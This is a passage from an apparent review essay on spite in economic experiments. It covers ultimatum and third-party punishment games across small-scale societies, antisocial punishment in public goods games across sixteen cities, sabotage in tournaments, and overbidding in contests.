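| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 48 | 12 | 88 | 25 |
| Accra (Ghana) | 44 | 13 | 88 | 26 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 44 | 20 | 93 | 31 |
| Emory students (United States) | 41 | 21 | 100 | 16 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26 | 25 | 100 | 9 |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 25 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 51 | 37 | 83 | 10 |
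| Gusii (Kenya) | 40 | 38 | 100 | 41 |

Henrich and colleagues found that the population people came from accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the lowest offer they would accept, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for 16 percent. If people refuse offers out of spite, then spite, or their readiness to act on it, must depend heavily on where they live.

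In the third-party punishment game, one player divides a pot with a second, who has no say. A third player, who has a sum equal to half the pot, can pay a tenth of the pot to fine the divider three tenths of it. If the pot is 100 and the divider keeps 90, a fine leaves the divider with 60 and the third player with 40 instead of 50. About two thirds of third players were willing to fine a divider who gave nothing. The share ranged from around 28 percent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli.

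Third players had not suffered the unfair division themselves, so personal revenge does not explain their fines. Envy might, since a divider who keeps 90 is 40 ahead of the third player and a fine cuts that lead to 20. The game is also a good test of unprovoked spite, because third players had to decide whether to fine dividers who gave away half or more. These dividers had treated nobody badly, were no richer than the third player and could not retaliate. According to Barr and colleagues, fines for giving away more than half were so scattered that they looked like inconsistencies. Only two of the roughly 360 third players chose to fine every possible division, as an indiscriminately spiteful person would if they were willing to give up a fifth of their money to do it.

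Henrich and colleagues also compared punishment with generosity in the dictator game. In societies where third players demanded a higher minimum offer before they would refrain from fining, people tended to give more. A minimum that was 10 points higher was associated with dictator gifts about 3 points higher, after adjusting for sample size and continent (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.1). This fits theories in which punishment and altruism evolve together, and fits less well with the idea that punishers are generally malicious. But the correlation is across about a dozen societies, so it does not show that the individuals who punished were the generous ones.

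The link also does not extend to refusals in the ultimatum game. In the averages that Barr and colleagues report for all 15 populations, the lowest offer people would accept is almost uncorrelated with dictator gifts (about 0.05). The Hadza and the Sursurunga often refused offers made to them but rarely paid to fine someone on another person's behalf. Price may be part of the reason, since refusing a tenth of the pot destroys nine times what it costs, while a fine destroys only three times its cost. But the pattern would also fit if many refusals in these two populations were personal retaliation and had little to do with upholding a rule.

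Comparing people's behavior in both roles could help separate spite from fairness. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025), a theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population, classifies players as spiteful if they offer little as proposer but demand a lot as responder, and as fair if they both offer and demand a lot. By that standard, most of the 15 populations look fair or undemanding, since the average offer was higher than the average minimum responders would accept. The exception is the Maragoli, who offered 25 percent on average and would not accept less than 30. However, different people played the two roles, and a low offer may only mean that the proposer was greedy or misjudged what others would accept.

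### Refusing more than half

Some people also refuse offers that are very good for them. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations that Henrich and colleagues studied, refusals became more common as offers rose from half the pot to all of it. In two of these, about half or more of the responders would have refused the whole pot. The true proportion may be slightly higher than 6 in 14, because responders in rural Missouri never had to decide about offers above half.

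People elsewhere also refuse "hyperfair" offers. *Confusion or fairness in the field* (Bahry and Wilson 2006) reports that when the game was run in two ethnically mixed republics of Russia, almost as many people refused both very low and very high offers as followed the usual pattern. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang 2004) lists further cases, including 9 percent of 1,035 readers of a German newspaper and 41 percent of 355 members of a Dutch survey panel. Researchers may have missed others because of how they asked. All the strategy-method studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled asked responders only for the minimum offer they would accept, so responders could not reject an offer for being too high.

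Spite explains these refusals poorly. The calculation with β showed that anyone who refused 8 out of 10 from a simple wish to harm would also refuse 5, but Barr and colleagues report that only some Sursurunga and Hadza responders refused an even split. A wish to be ahead does not explain the refusals either, because the responder gives up a large lead by refusing.

A strong enough dislike of inequality in both directions predicts that responders will refuse very high offers as well as low ones. In the model that Barr and colleagues use, a responder who receives a share x of the pot gets a utility of x − (α/4)(1 − 2x)², where α measures how much they dislike inequality. Refusing gives both players nothing and has a utility of zero. If α is 12, the responder accepts offers from a third to three quarters of the pot and refuses all others. If α is below 4, they would accept even the whole pot.

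This model fits some populations much better than others. The lowest offer the Gusii would accept averaged 38 percent, which would require an α of about 26. Someone with an α that high should also refuse offers above about 66 percent, but no Gusii responder refused any high offer. In Accra and Sanquianga, people often refused high offers but accepted quite low ones. Barr and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion explains most of the behaviour in their three games, but suspect that vengeance also plays a part. The Gusii results also suggest vengeance, since they objected only to getting too little. But the Gusii were also among the most willing to fine people for treating someone else badly, so a strict rule about sharing could also explain their refusals.

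Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues studied motives by recording what people said while they decided. They ran the game at Sichuan University in Chengdu with groups of students, mostly three to a group, who had to agree on which divisions of 20 tokens to accept. Of the 36 responder groups, 19 (53 percent) refused at least one offer of more than half the tokens. Two coders sorted the reasons these 19 groups gave, and many gave several.

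Eleven groups showed concern for the other side or for balance. One of them rejected 19 tokens because it would get so much and the proposers so little. Ten groups followed rules of their own, such as playing rock, paper, scissors, and eight said nobody would make such a high offer anyway. Three gave emotional or moral reasons, including a bad conscience. Two groups disliked particular numbers, and one had ticked the wrong box.

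In 24 of the 36 sessions, the proposers received 8 tokens if the responders refused, so responders who refused an offer of more than 12 tokens left the proposers better off than if they had accepted. Half of the responder groups in these sessions refused at least one offer of more than half the tokens, compared with 7 of 12 in the sessions where refusal left both sides with nothing. This is further evidence against spite, although fewer groups in the 8-token sessions said they were concerned about the other side.

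Suspicion came up occasionally in the discussions. One student said that a piece of cake falling from heaven had to be a trap. The game was anonymous and played only once, so the proposer had nothing to gain from a trap, but people who rarely get generous offers from strangers may still be suspicious.

Another explanation is that people fear the obligation that comes with a large gift. The economics textbook unit *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ, gives this as one reason for refusals in Papua New Guinea, where a recipient might find it hard to return the favour. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues expected to hear the same argument in China, where large gifts also create obligations, but no group made it. This counts against fear of obligation as a general explanation, but it is weak evidence about Papua New Guinea, where the proposer came from the responder's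 own community and the custom may be stronger.

Misunderstanding is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Under the strategy method, responders decide about offers they do not expect to receive, so refusing a very high one has almost no expected cost. They may refuse without thinking carefully, or to show the researcher that they are not greedy. In Chengdu, 7 of the 19 groups refused offers in no clear pattern, and these tended to be groups that had invented their own rules or misread the real ones. The other 12 had systematic limits on which offers they would accept.

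Several findings suggest that confusion does not fully explain the refusals of high offers. Henrich and colleagues tested everyone's understanding beforehand. Earlier experiments, in which responders reacted to a real offer rather than hypothetical ones, also found such refusals, particularly among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea. Groups behaving modestly on camera were not the only cause either. When individuals played without observers in a follow-up to the Chengdu experiment, 38 of 89 responders (43 percent, though the paper gives 47) refused some high offer. A norm of equal division seems the best single explanation, although the strategy method probably inflates the refusal rates.

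Spite is less likely to explain refusals of low offers in populations where people also refuse high ones. A person who refuses both 2 and 8 out of 10 probably objects to unequal divisions in general, and the proposer's loss is a side effect of preventing one. When people refuse only low offers, their choices alone are not enough to tell whether the motive is this objection, envy or revenge.

### Punishment outside the experiment

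Critics of these experiments object that people in small societies rarely punish one another like this in everyday life. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems*, reviewed 28 studies comparing punishment across societies and wrote that its role outside the laboratory is still debated. They cite case studies, including work on the Mentawai of Indonesia and the Enga of Papua New Guinea, suggesting that third-party punishment is rare or absent in several societies.

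The objection applies more strongly to the fines than to the refusals. Turning down a bad deal is ordinary, but few people outside a laboratory have the chance to pay a small fee to have a stranger fined in secret. The experiments also remove the main reason not to punish, because the target cannot find out who was responsible. In a village, the target usually can, and may have relatives who will take their side. Molho and colleagues note that punishment can lead to cycles of revenge when targets can retaliate, and that people have other ways to deal with rule-breakers. Third-party punishment could therefore be rare in a society where many people would punish if it were safe.

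The experiments do not seem to create this willingness by themselves, since most Hadza and Tsimane third players declined to fine even a divider who gave nothing, although they had the same opportunity as the Gusii and the Maragoli. But a fine in such a game shows only what someone would do when harming another person costs little and is anonymous, so it is a poor guide to how often people in that society actually harm each other. The same applies to spite, since fear of retaliation outside the game would restrain a spiteful person at least as much as someone trying to uphold a rule.

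## Punishment of cooperators in sixteen cities

Third parties in small-scale societies rarely fined anyone for sharing generously, but university students in some cities often pay to punish the more generous members of their own group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found that such punishment was rare in Boston and common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. Much of it may have been revenge rather than spite, and the comparison between countries is less secure than the number of students suggests.

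### One round of the game

Students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Players then saw one another's contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of the others. Each token spent removed three from the target. Everyone decided at the same time, and nobody learned who had punished them. The groups also played ten rounds without punishment, usually beforehand.

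Suppose three members contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes 5. The project holds 65 tokens and pays each member 26. The cooperators then have 26 each, and the low contributor, who kept 15, has 41. If each cooperator spends 2 tokens to punish the low contributor, that player loses 18 and ends with 23, one less than each cooperator's 24.

The low contributor can punish too. If the low contributor spends 5 tokens to punish one of the cooperators, the low contributor's earnings fall from 41 to 36 and the cooperator's fall from 26 to 11, so the gap grows from 15 to 25. A player would do this to get a bigger lead, to avenge a fine from the round before, or simply to make the cooperator lose money.

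Antisocial punishment includes fines between equal contributors, so it covers a cooperator who punishes another cooperator and a non-contributor who punishes another non-contributor. The punisher in the second case may be trying, hypocritically, to get more money into the project.

### From Boston to Muscat

The cities differed little in how severely people punished free-riders (p = 0.059) but a great deal in antisocial punishment (p < 0.001). In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 tokens if the shortfall was smaller. They spent very little punishing anyone who had matched or exceeded their contribution. In some other cities, people punished such members as harshly as free-riders.

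The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens. The numbers of students come from Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni's 2019 reanalysis of the data, *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*.

| City | Students | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
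| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
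| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, contributions had little to do with a city's place in this table. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston and twice as much as students in Melbourne, so they were not unusually reluctant to cooperate. Once players could punish one another, contributions nearly doubled in Boston and nearly tripled in Melbourne but did not change in Muscat. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

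Herrmann and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.90 between a city's antisocial punishment and its contributions in the game with punishment. The order of cities in the table gives a weaker but still strong correlation of about −0.78, presumably because the paper averages punishment in two slightly different ways.

Discouragement among punished cooperators explains only part of the relationship. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?* that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who had received antisocial punishment did not go on to contribute less. In cities where antisocial punishment was more common, low contributors also raised their contributions less for each point of punishment they received (a correlation of −0.87), perhaps because they expected to be punished even if they contributed more.

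Low cooperation may also cause some of the antisocial punishment. Contributions in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment, were already lower in the cities that later had more antisocial punishment (−0.78). Comparing groups within the same city partly avoids this problem. Among groups that started at the same contribution level, each additional point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower over the remaining rounds.

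### Who punishes whom

The pattern might depend on counting equal contributors as antisocial targets. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, checked this with another definition, under which punishment is "perverse" if the target contributed at least the group average. Suppose four members contribute 2, 6, 10 and 18, an average of 9. If the member who gave 2 fines the one who gave 6, the fine is antisocial but not perverse. The reverse is true if the member who gave 18 fines the one who gave 10.

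The share of punishment that was antisocial and the share that was perverse had a correlation of 0.93 across the cities, so the pattern holds under both definitions. The check is incomplete because when everyone in a group contributes the same amount, a fine that one member imposes on another is both antisocial and perverse.

Fu and Putterman also find that perverse punishment discourages contributions more than antisocial punishment does. Players could not see who had fined them, but they could see whether they had contributed more than the average. People significantly reduced their contributions after perverse punishment in 8 of the 16 cities, and after antisocial punishment in 5.

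Players in different cities also had different opportunities to punish. In the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, 11.8 percent of all chances to punish involved a target who was below the group average but had still contributed at least as much as the punisher, compared with 5.8 percent in the other eight. But players in the first eight cities also used these chances more often (28.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent), so low contributions do not fully explain the difference in punishment.

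Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, compared the punishment received by people who contributed more and people who contributed less, regardless of what the punisher had contributed. Higher contributions did not attract more punishment in any city. Each additional token a player contributed generally reduced the punishment they received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, except in Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship. Andrews also found that people who contributed nothing punished one another more often than they punished cooperators.

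These results are hard to explain by a general hostility to cooperators. The lack of any relationship in Riyadh and Muscat would be consistent with a taste for harming others indiscriminately, but revenge against unknown punishers could produce much the same pattern.

In most places, only a minority of people punish cooperators. In the published version of their reanalysis (2020), Bruhin and colleagues set aside the 17.7 percent of students who never punished and used a statistical model to sort the rest into types. About 30 percent of the remaining students, or a quarter of the total, punished both free-riders and cooperators, while the others punished only free-riders. The researchers found no separate type that punished only cooperators.

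The earlier version has somewhat different overall shares but breaks them down by region. In the Arabic-speaking and ex-communist cities, 44 to 59 percent of students punished both free-riders and cooperators, compared with 18 to 22 percent in the English-speaking, Protestant European, Chinese and Korean cities. Groups made up entirely of these students earned 41 percent less than groups with none. Personality may explain some of the variation within a city, since sadism predicts antisocial punishment.

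### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues tried to explain the differences between cities with two national indicators. One, a measure of civic norms, comes from the World Values Survey, in which representative samples rate tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified). The score is the national average, which ranged from 6.91 to 9.79 in the countries they studied, nearly the whole range found worldwide.

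The rule-of-law indicator combines many sources on contract enforcement, the police, the courts, and the likelihood of crime and violence. Its scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and these countries scored between −1.23 and 1.96. The rationale for using it is that people who trust the authorities to deal with wrongdoers have less need for revenge and may come to disapprove of it.

Antisocial punishment was significantly higher where civic norms were weaker and where the rule of law was weaker. Both associations held in a regression that included both indicators and controlled for the contributions of the punisher, the target and the other group members. Participants punished free-riders more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but the rule of law made no significant difference.

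The regression on antisocial punishment used nearly 20,000 decisions, but the two indicators vary only between countries, and there are at most 15 of those because Zurich and St. Gallen share the Swiss scores. Herrmann and colleagues calculated their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, by treating groups as independent. This accounts for group members reacting to one another, but not for anything else that students in a city have in common, such as how their university recruits participants. Eleven groups in Athens provide little more evidence about the effect of Greek civic norms than one group would.

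The estimate for civic norms is 1.99 standard errors from zero when the regression also includes the rule of law. With thousands of independent observations, that is just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 15 countries and two national scores, the threshold is about 2.18, so the estimate would not be significant even if its standard error stayed the same, and the standard error would probably grow. The estimate for the rule of law (2.43 standard errors) would remain significant only if its standard error grew by no more than about a tenth. The evidence for civic norms is stronger when the regression omits the rule of law, but the estimate may then reflect the rule of law instead.

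Antisocial punishment also correlates with other national characteristics, including how collectivist a society is. Countries with effective courts are often rich and individualist as well, and a sample of 15 countries is too small to show which of these characteristics matters.

The evidence that the cities differ is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why, because groups are the right unit for comparing cities. But each city is represented only by university students, and Melbourne by just 40 of them. Herrmann and colleagues chose students so that age and social background would be similar everywhere, which makes the cities easier to compare but leaves out most of each population.

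A meta-analysis of 18 societies by Balliet and Van Lange, cited by Raihani and Bshary, provides some independent support for a cultural difference in how punishment works. In it, the threat of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. It also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if punishment worked.

Antisocial punishment also depends on the game, even within one culture. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) compared two games in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, it again undermined cooperation. In a version where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, people punished less and punishment raised contributions substantially. The large effect of changing how the project paid out suggests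 that students in the region did not have a fixed taste for harming cooperators.

Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, tested students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey in a game with only one round of punishment, so nobody could punish in revenge for an earlier fine. Based on the earlier results, they expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey. They found almost none there, and slightly more in the United States and Britain.

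With punishment available, students in Morocco and Turkey contributed about 5.4 tokens out of 20, compared with 8.1 in the United States and 10.4 in Britain. They seem to have given less mainly because they expected others to contribute less. In a simulation, these expectations accounted for 38 percent of the difference between the two pairs of countries, while willingness to match others' contributions accounted for only 5 percent.

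This is good evidence against the idea that students in some countries simply enjoy punishing cooperators. It is not conclusive, because the main analysis included only 80 Moroccans and 86 Turks, and punishment was less effective, with a ratio of 1 to 2. Weber and colleagues also describe earlier one-shot experiments by Gächter and Herrmann in which Russians punished cooperators and Swiss participants hardly ever did, so some antisocial punishment occurs even when there is nothing to avenge.

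### Revenge

In the 16 cities taken together, players engaged in more antisocial punishment after a round in which they had been punished. The effect was significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation in most of the cities.

One objection is that players did not know whom to take revenge on. *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, which compares rivalry and revenge as motives, rules out precisely targeted revenge in its own experiment for this reason. But Fu and Putterman calculate that a below-average contributor who guessed that the punisher was someone more cooperative would have been right about 90 percent of the time in the more cooperative cities and 75 percent in the others.

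Punishing cooperators out of revenge would still be spiteful, since vengefulness is a form of spite. But the groups stayed together, so low contributors who retaliated may also have hoped to deter cooperators from punishing them again. That motive is selfish, and it disappears in a one-shot game, as does most of the antisocial punishment in Turkey.

Cultural attitudes to revenge could explain why the effect varies. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, analysed 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions in 46 present-day countries, and found that people rely more on revenge where they hold beliefs about honour. In such cultures, a person can lose moral standing because of what someone else does and has to respond to win it back. A student with these beliefs might take even a deserved anonymous fine as an insult. Otto used ethnographic records and surveys,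 so the link to this game is a guess.

Some experimenters have added further stages in which players can punish the punishers. Early results, including those of Nikiforakis (2008), suggested that this made groups worse off. But *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable* (Fu, Ji and colleagues, 2017) found that cooperation improved as much with these extra stages as with a single punishment stage, so the chance to take revenge is evidently not enough to ruin cooperation. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) note in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* that groups usually make little or no net gain even when contributions rise, because punishment is costly and sometimes hits the wrong people.

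### Do-gooders, conformity and strangers

Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. If low contributors punished out of resentment toward people who make them look bad, they should punish the most generous members hardest. Andrews did find that people who contributed between 1 and 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than those who contributed between 10 and 19. Resentment could explain this, but so could revenge, since low contributors receive more fines.

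Another possibility is that people punish anyone who departs from what most others do, in which case they should punish cooperators mainly where cooperation is rare. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied how common cooperation was in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by not cooperating. Antisocial punishment instead rose when cooperation was more common. The pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups, so the experiment does not rule out this explanation for groups of four.

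Distrust of strangers might also matter, because most of the players did not know each other. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* proposes that people are less likely to punish cooperators they see as part of their own group. People in collectivist societies may be quicker to regard strangers as outsiders, which would fit the correlation with collectivism. The results from Weber and colleagues count against this. In survey data they cite, 20 percent of Moroccans and 14 percent of Turks think most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 5 or 6 percent in Britain and the United States, yet the Moroccan and Turkish students hardly punished cooperators. Distrust seems to explain low contributions better than it explains paying to harm high contributors.

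### Widening the gap

Sylwester and colleagues argue that people punish cooperators to compete for status. In an anonymous game, the punisher cannot gain a reputation, but can still end up further ahead of the target. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, tested this by changing the punishment ratio in a one-shot, three-player game in Zurich. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect. If only one defected, that player earned 44 and the two cooperators earned 24 each. Players chose their punishments by the strategy method.

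In the high-sanction condition, each token spent on punishment removed 3.33 tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector. In the low-sanction condition, it removed only one, so punishing did not change the gap between the punisher's and the target's earnings. The table gives the percentage of players who punished.

| Punisher and target | High sanction | Low sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0 | 0.0 |
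| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4 | 2.2 |
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5 | 59.6 |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Falk and colleagues conclude that defectors punish because they want to increase the difference in earnings. Cooperators who punished defectors clearly had a different motive. They imposed almost the same losses in both conditions, even though doing so when sanctions were weak cost them about two and a half times as much and did not reduce inequality.

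The conclusion about defectors is less certain, because the change in the ratio also made harm more expensive. Suppose a defector does not care about the gap but would pay up to half a token to make a cooperator lose one. That defector punishes when a token removes 3.33 and stops when it removes only one, just as someone who wants to get further ahead would. The experiment does establish that the defectors wanted the harm only when it was cheap.

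The 34 percent may also be too high. When players responded to actual choices instead of hypothetical ones, 4 of 23 defectors (17.4 percent) punished cooperators, though that sample is small.

Other experiments have found antisocial punishment at ratios less favourable to the punisher. In one by Egas and Riedl (2008), described by Sylwester and colleagues, it made up 28 percent of all acts of punishment when each unit spent destroyed three, and about 20 percent when each unit spent destroyed one. Among Carpenter's (2007) American participants, free-riders who punished cooperators did not respond to the price.

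In Egas and Riedl's experiment, antisocial punishment still made up 13 percent of all acts of punishment even when punishers had to pay three tokens to destroy one. They lost more than the people they punished, so a wish to get ahead cannot explain their choice, but revenge might, since the game had several rounds.

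## Choosing less to stay ahead, sabotage and overbidding in contests

Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between two hypothetical worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn 50,000 dollars a year and everyone else would earn 25,000. In the second, they would earn 100,000 and everyone else would earn 200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 percent of the 257 staff, faculty members and students surveyed at the Harvard School of Public Health chose the first world, where they could buy half as much but would earn more than everyone else.

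This looks like money burning at a ratio of 1 to 3.5, since the respondent gives up 50,000 and everyone else loses 175,000. But people could prefer the first world without wanting anyone to have less, because in the second, richer neighbours might outbid them for houses near good schools. The question fixes prices to rule this out, but respondents may not have believed that prices would stay the same with everyone else so much richer. They may also dislike being behind. A better test of spite would offer 100,000 for everyone as the alternative. Anyone who still chose 50,000 would be giving up half their income even though nobody would be ahead of them in either world.

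Solnick and Hemenway asked similar questions about other goods. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most "positional", meaning that many respondents would accept less of them to have more than others. Vacation time was the least positional. In their 2005 survey, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents also made positional choices more often about good things, such as restaurant meals, than about bad things, such as potholes.

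These differences suggest that people care about what rank brings them. Being better looking than others helps in finding a partner, while a colleague's longer vacation does not make one's own less enjoyable. Someone who just wanted others to be worse off would have at least as much reason to wish them bad health or bad roads. Rank may also matter only up to a point. The University of Vermont summed up Solnick's later research on how Americans want to compare with their neighbours as "just ahead of the Joneses", whereas a spiteful person would presumably want their neighbours to be much further behind.

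All these answers are hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* concludes that they depend on how researchers construct the questions and how much respondents know. It also argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income rather than relative income. Experiments with real money are therefore more informative.

### Sabotage that pays

In a tournament, a worker can get ahead by doing better or by making a rival do worse. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) studied this choice with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Groups of one employer and three workers stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and how much more the winner would get than the two losers. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and usually also a level of sabotage, which lowered the output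 of both other workers. Luck could add or subtract up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won.

Sabotage of k units cost the worker k²/20 talers, the experimental currency. Given these rules, workers who care only about money should choose k equal to one twelfth of the gap between the winner's pay and a loser's. If the gap is 120 talers, they should choose 10 units of sabotage, which cost 5 talers, or 2.5 cents. If there is no gap, they should not sabotage.

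Harbring and Irlenbusch found that sabotage and effort both rose with the gap between winners' and losers' pay. Higher total pay increased effort but left sabotage unchanged. Self-interest predicts both sabotage results, since the reward for harming a rival depends on the gap and not on the total. They also cite a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, who found signs that football teams played both harder and dirtier after a rule change increased the reward for winning.

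To measure sabotage that does not pay, Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the predicted selfish amount from what contestants destroyed in such experiments. The remainder is an unreliable measure of spite. Five units of sabotage cost less than one cent, so a careless choice was almost free. Workers also could not choose less than zero, so when the gap was zero, every mistake counted as sabotage.

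When all three workers received the same pay whatever they produced, sabotage took no money from the other workers, but the employer lost 3 talers for each unit of output destroyed. It is therefore unclear whom the saboteurs meant to harm. They might have been angry at the employer about low pay.

The instructions normally called the two choices "A" and "B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch called them "work" and "sabotage" and presented the game as a job, workers sabotaged less. The wording did not change what anyone could gain or destroy, so some workers seem to have been willing to harm their rivals only while they could avoid thinking of it as sabotage. This suggests that they did not want the harm for its own sake, unless they wanted it but were ashamed of it.

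Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) compared piece rates, which pay each person for their own output, with a tournament for a prize. Participants did a real task and then reported on one another's work, so they could under-report what a rival had produced. Doing so earns nothing under piece rates but can win the prize in a tournament. Participants under-reported more in the tournament, which again suggests that the prize was a large part of the motive. They also worked less hard because they expected rivals to under-report their output. The tournament raised effort only when rivals could not interfere with the evaluations.

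### Sabotage for rank alone

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat wage, with no prize for ranking higher, and told some of them their rank. Those who learned their rank worked harder on average, and some paid to reduce others' measured performance or to inflate their own.

Financial self-interest cannot explain either choice. Paying to inflate one's own score suggests a desire for rank, since it harms others only by moving them down the ranking. The same desire could explain the sabotage, because lowering a rival's score also changes the ranking. To detect spite, an experimenter could offer both methods, priced so that the same money bought the same gain in rank. Someone who wanted only a higher rank would have no preference, while a spiteful person would choose to lower the rival's score. Even then, sabotage under a flat wage does milder harm than burning money,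 because the victim loses only rank and perhaps pride.

In the same experiment, people worked less hard when others could sabotage them. D'Exelle, Habraken and Verschoor, in *Effort and Social Comparison*, found a different response in Uganda. Participants in groups of four counted the zeros in tables of ones and zeros and earned money for each correct answer. They did this twice, and some groups knew before the second round that members would be able to burn each other's earnings. Burning cost a tenth of the amount destroyed, and the experimenters carried out only one randomly chosen member's decisions.

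High performers were the main targets, as richer players had been in the Warwick experiment. When participants knew how everyone had done in the first round, the threat of burning led high performers to work more accurately rather than earn less to avoid attack. Without the threat, the same information reduced inequality by helping low performers improve, but inequality did not fall when participants faced the threat.

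### Why a high bid looks like spite

Many experiments on competition use a Tullock contest, in which players bid for a prize but cannot attack each other directly. Everyone pays their own bid, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total bids, as in a raffle where players can buy as many tickets as they want.

Suppose two players compete for a prize V, and one bids x while the other bids y. The first player's expected payoff is

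Vx/(x + y) − x.

Bidding slightly more raises expected winnings at a rate of Vy/(x + y)² and costs 1 per unit, so the best bid is the one at which the two rates are equal. If both players reason this way, x equals y, the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, and each bids V/4.

Now suppose each player also subtracts s times the rival's payoff from their own. Because there is only one prize, raising one player's expected winnings lowers the rival's by the same amount. The benefit of bidding more is therefore (1 + s) times as large, and each player bids (1 + s)V/4.

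With a prize of 16, selfish players bid 4 each and expect to earn 4. If s is 0.5, they bid 6 each and expect to earn only 2. A player who bids 6 against a selfish rival's 4 has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects to earn 3.6, while the rival's expected earnings fall from 4 to 2.4. The higher bid therefore costs the player 0.4 and the rival 1.6, the same ratio as paying 1 to burn 4 of someone else's money.

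But a player who enjoys winning would bid the same amount. If winning is worth an extra sV, here 8, the prize is in effect worth 24 instead of 16, and each player again bids 6. The two motives lead to the same best bid against any bid the rival might make, so researchers cannot tell them apart by collecting more data from the same game.

Researchers interpret the extra term differently. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews a model by Mago and colleagues in which the term represents the pursuit of status, and notes that Herrmann and Orzen (2008) interpret it as a dislike of being behind. Neither motive is necessarily spite. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 percent of their participants were status-seekers and that 51 percent got some satisfaction from winning itself. The 67 percent figure may be too high, since people who bid too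 much by mistake can look like status-seekers.

### How much people overbid

People in contests usually bid well above the level predicted for selfish players. Sheremeta found significant overbidding in 28 of 30 studies, with median overbidding of 72 percent. In some studies, participants lost money on average.

Spite would have to be very common to explain overbidding on its own. In the two-player version of an experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants overbid by 30 percent, which corresponds to an s of 0.3, meaning that a player would give up 30 cents to make the rival lose a dollar. Such a player should also be willing to pay $1 to destroy $5 of someone else's money, yet most people decline such offers in one-sided destruction games. Competing with someone may make people more spiteful towards them, or a few extremely spiteful bidders may pull up the average, but spite would still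 be an unlikely explanation for typical overbidding.

Lim and colleagues found that overbidding rose with the number of players, from 30 percent with two to 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. If players subtract s times the average payoff of their rivals from their own payoff, predicted overbidding is s/(n − 1), where n is the number of players. This kind of spite should therefore produce less overbidding in larger groups, because each rival suffers only part of the harm. A fixed joy of winning would raise bids by the same percentage in every group, so it does not explain the increase either.

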